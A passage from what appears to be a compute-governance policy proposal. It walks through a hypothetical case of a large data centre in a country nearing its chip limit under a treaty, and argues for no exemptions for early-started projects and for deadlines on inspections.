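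Suppose a lower-income country has 40,000 chips. In January 2028, a company gets approval for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, due to open in January 2030, and orders the chips. The country's extra time would end in January 2029, a year before the site opens. Under the aid donors' method, the country would first exceed the limit in 2030, 2032 would be its third year above the limit, and it might leave the group in January 2034. By then the site could have performed more than 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for 12 training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each.

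The company should be allowed to finish the site, but it should get no exemption for having started early. An exemption for projects under way would encourage companies to collect approvals in every country close to the limit, and they could claim far more than they meant to build. Humain, for example, plans for 600,000 chips, but its first phase has 18,000. The Multilateral Fund kept paying for projects it had approved before a country lost its status, but those projects removed CFCs. Finishing a data centre adds to the risk that the treaty is meant to control.

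Complying from the first day would cost the company little if inspectors came during construction. If they came only at the end and kept the chips switched off for three months, a 100-megawatt site could lose about $180 million, judging by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model for the United States. The agreement should therefore give inspectors a deadline and let construction continue while they work. If they missed the deadline, the site could start running under remote monitoring, as long as the owner had declared every chip and kept to the limit on training.
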